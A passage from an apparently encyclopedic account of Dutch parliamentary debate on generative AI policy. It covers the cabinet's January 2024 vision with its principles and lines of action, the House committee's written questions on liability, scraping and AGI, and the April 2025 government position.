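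In a third motion from the debate, Van Weerdenburg and Wybren van Haga asked the government to set up the AI coordination centre that the WRR had recommended. Adriaansens advised against it because ministries, supervisors and a coalition of more than 500 organisations already worked together. In January Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked Van Huffelen about a centre to bring expertise together, hoping to create "some movement", but she had not promised a motion. The House rejected the motion, with D66 and the other three coalition parties voting against it.

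### The government-wide vision of January 2024

The cabinet took nine months to produce the vision. According to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota overheidsbrede visie op generatieve AI* (2024), an internal note to Van Huffelen, all ministries, other levels of government and a group of outside organisations commented on drafts from September 2023. The council of ministers discussed the text on 12 January 2024, and the House received it six days later. By then Dekker-Abdulaziz had left parliament and the cabinet was serving as a caretaker.

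In the accompanying letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties and two other ministries wrote that the vision carried out the motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski. This makes it the clearest result of Dekker-Abdulaziz's work on AI. She had asked about new AI products in general, with generative AI as an example, but Rijksoverheid's *Overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* covers only generative AI.

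The cabinet set four principles for generative AI in the Netherlands:

1. People develop and use it safely.
2. They develop and use it fairly.
3. It serves human welfare and autonomy.
4. It contributes to sustainability and prosperity.

The letter included most of the risks that Dekker-Abdulaziz had raised: discrimination, privacy violations, job losses and energy use. The cabinet added disinformation, copyright, the market power of a few technology companies and the country's dependence on language models from outside Europe. It also mentioned possible disruption of vital processes. It described opportunities and risks separately, but noted that the same capability could be either, depending on how people developed and used it.

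Six lines of action followed:

| Line of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Working together | Public discussions; trials of generative AI in public services |
| Following developments | A monitor of government use; a possible advisory body; advice from the Social and Economic Council (SER) on the consequences for work |
| Making and applying law | Preparing for the AI Act; checking whether existing rules are sufficient |
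| Increasing knowledge | Guidance for central government organisations; stricter purchasing conditions |
| Innovating | GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model; a possible national test facility |
| Supervising | Checking whether supervisors have enough expertise, staff and money |

Some of this was already under way, including GPT-NL. Other plans were only ideas, and the cabinet noted that decisions on new measures and their funding might be left to the next cabinet. The vision gave the House the comprehensive account it had asked for, but committed the government to fewer actions than it listed.

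The idea for the advisory body also came from Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski. In a later motion, they asked the government to investigate whether such a body could give quick advice on AI developments that could not wait for new laws, and whether it should be part of an existing organisation. The cabinet said it was exploring a "Rapid Response Team" at the highest level.

The outcome of the companion motion is less clear. The cabinet said in the vision that its overview of opportunities and risks partly answered the motion, but the overview arrived about half a year after Rajkowski's deadline. The cabinet had consulted companies and other organisations while writing the vision, but it may not have asked them what they were doing to reduce the risks of their own AI.

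### The House's criticism

The Committee on Digital Affairs sent its questions on 16 February 2024 and received the answers on 27 June, days before a new cabinet took office. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) contains both. The combined GroenLinks-PvdA group was the most critical. Its members found the account of opportunities and risks thorough but said it lacked a clear choice between them. They wanted far-reaching regulation of the companies behind AI models and firm guarantees for the public interest before the country made full use of the technology.

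Van Huffelen referred the members mainly to the AI Act, including on liability. In its vision, the cabinet had asked who was responsible for harmful output: the developer of the model, the developer of the application, the organisation that introduced it or the user. The members thought the question was fair but expected the cabinet to answer it. She replied that responsibility should lie with whoever was able to bear it, and explained how the Act divides duties among those involved.

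The members also asked why the cabinet wrote of "possible" violations of privacy, data protection and copyright when developers had trained models on data scraped from the internet. They considered this a proven problem. In its reply, the cabinet addressed only copyright. It explained that the law allows such copying if the developer has lawful access and the maker has not expressly reserved the rights, so not all scraping is illegal.

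In other answers, Van Huffelen acknowledged that no existing technique could fully prevent language models from presenting false information as fact. She said a new government team for testing AI could not force developers to be open about their models, since its job was to advise policymakers and build technical tools. She did not want to stop buying foreign models, because Dutch organisations would then miss out on the newest technology. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and its enterprise agency had awarded 13.5 million euros to GPT-NL, which was to provide a more transparent alternative.

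The exchange came closest to the risks of much more capable AI when the GroenLinks-PvdA members asked whether the government was working on a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the cabinet defined as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They found the vision vague on this point. Van Huffelen answered that scientists agreed AGI did not yet exist but disagreed about whether and when it would. She said the government would follow developments closely, and that if a model showed signs of AGI, the AI Act would require its developer to identify and reduce the risks. She did not announce a separate strategy or mention the research that the House had unanimously asked the government to encourage.

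The VVD asked about energy use, foreign language models and the influence of the proposed advisory body. Van Huffelen said that three ministries were still exploring the body and that its form and powers were not settled.

### The position of April 2025

On 22 April 2025, the next cabinet's state secretary sent the House a letter with a government-wide position on generative AI. The committee again responded with written questions, which the government answered on 29 August, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025). The position continued a line of policy that had started with Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion, and the 2024 vision had already promised guidance for government organisations. But her influence on the position was probably indirect, because the previous cabinet had presented the vision as its answer to her motion fifteen months earlier, and other members were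 now responsible for questioning the government about the policy that followed.
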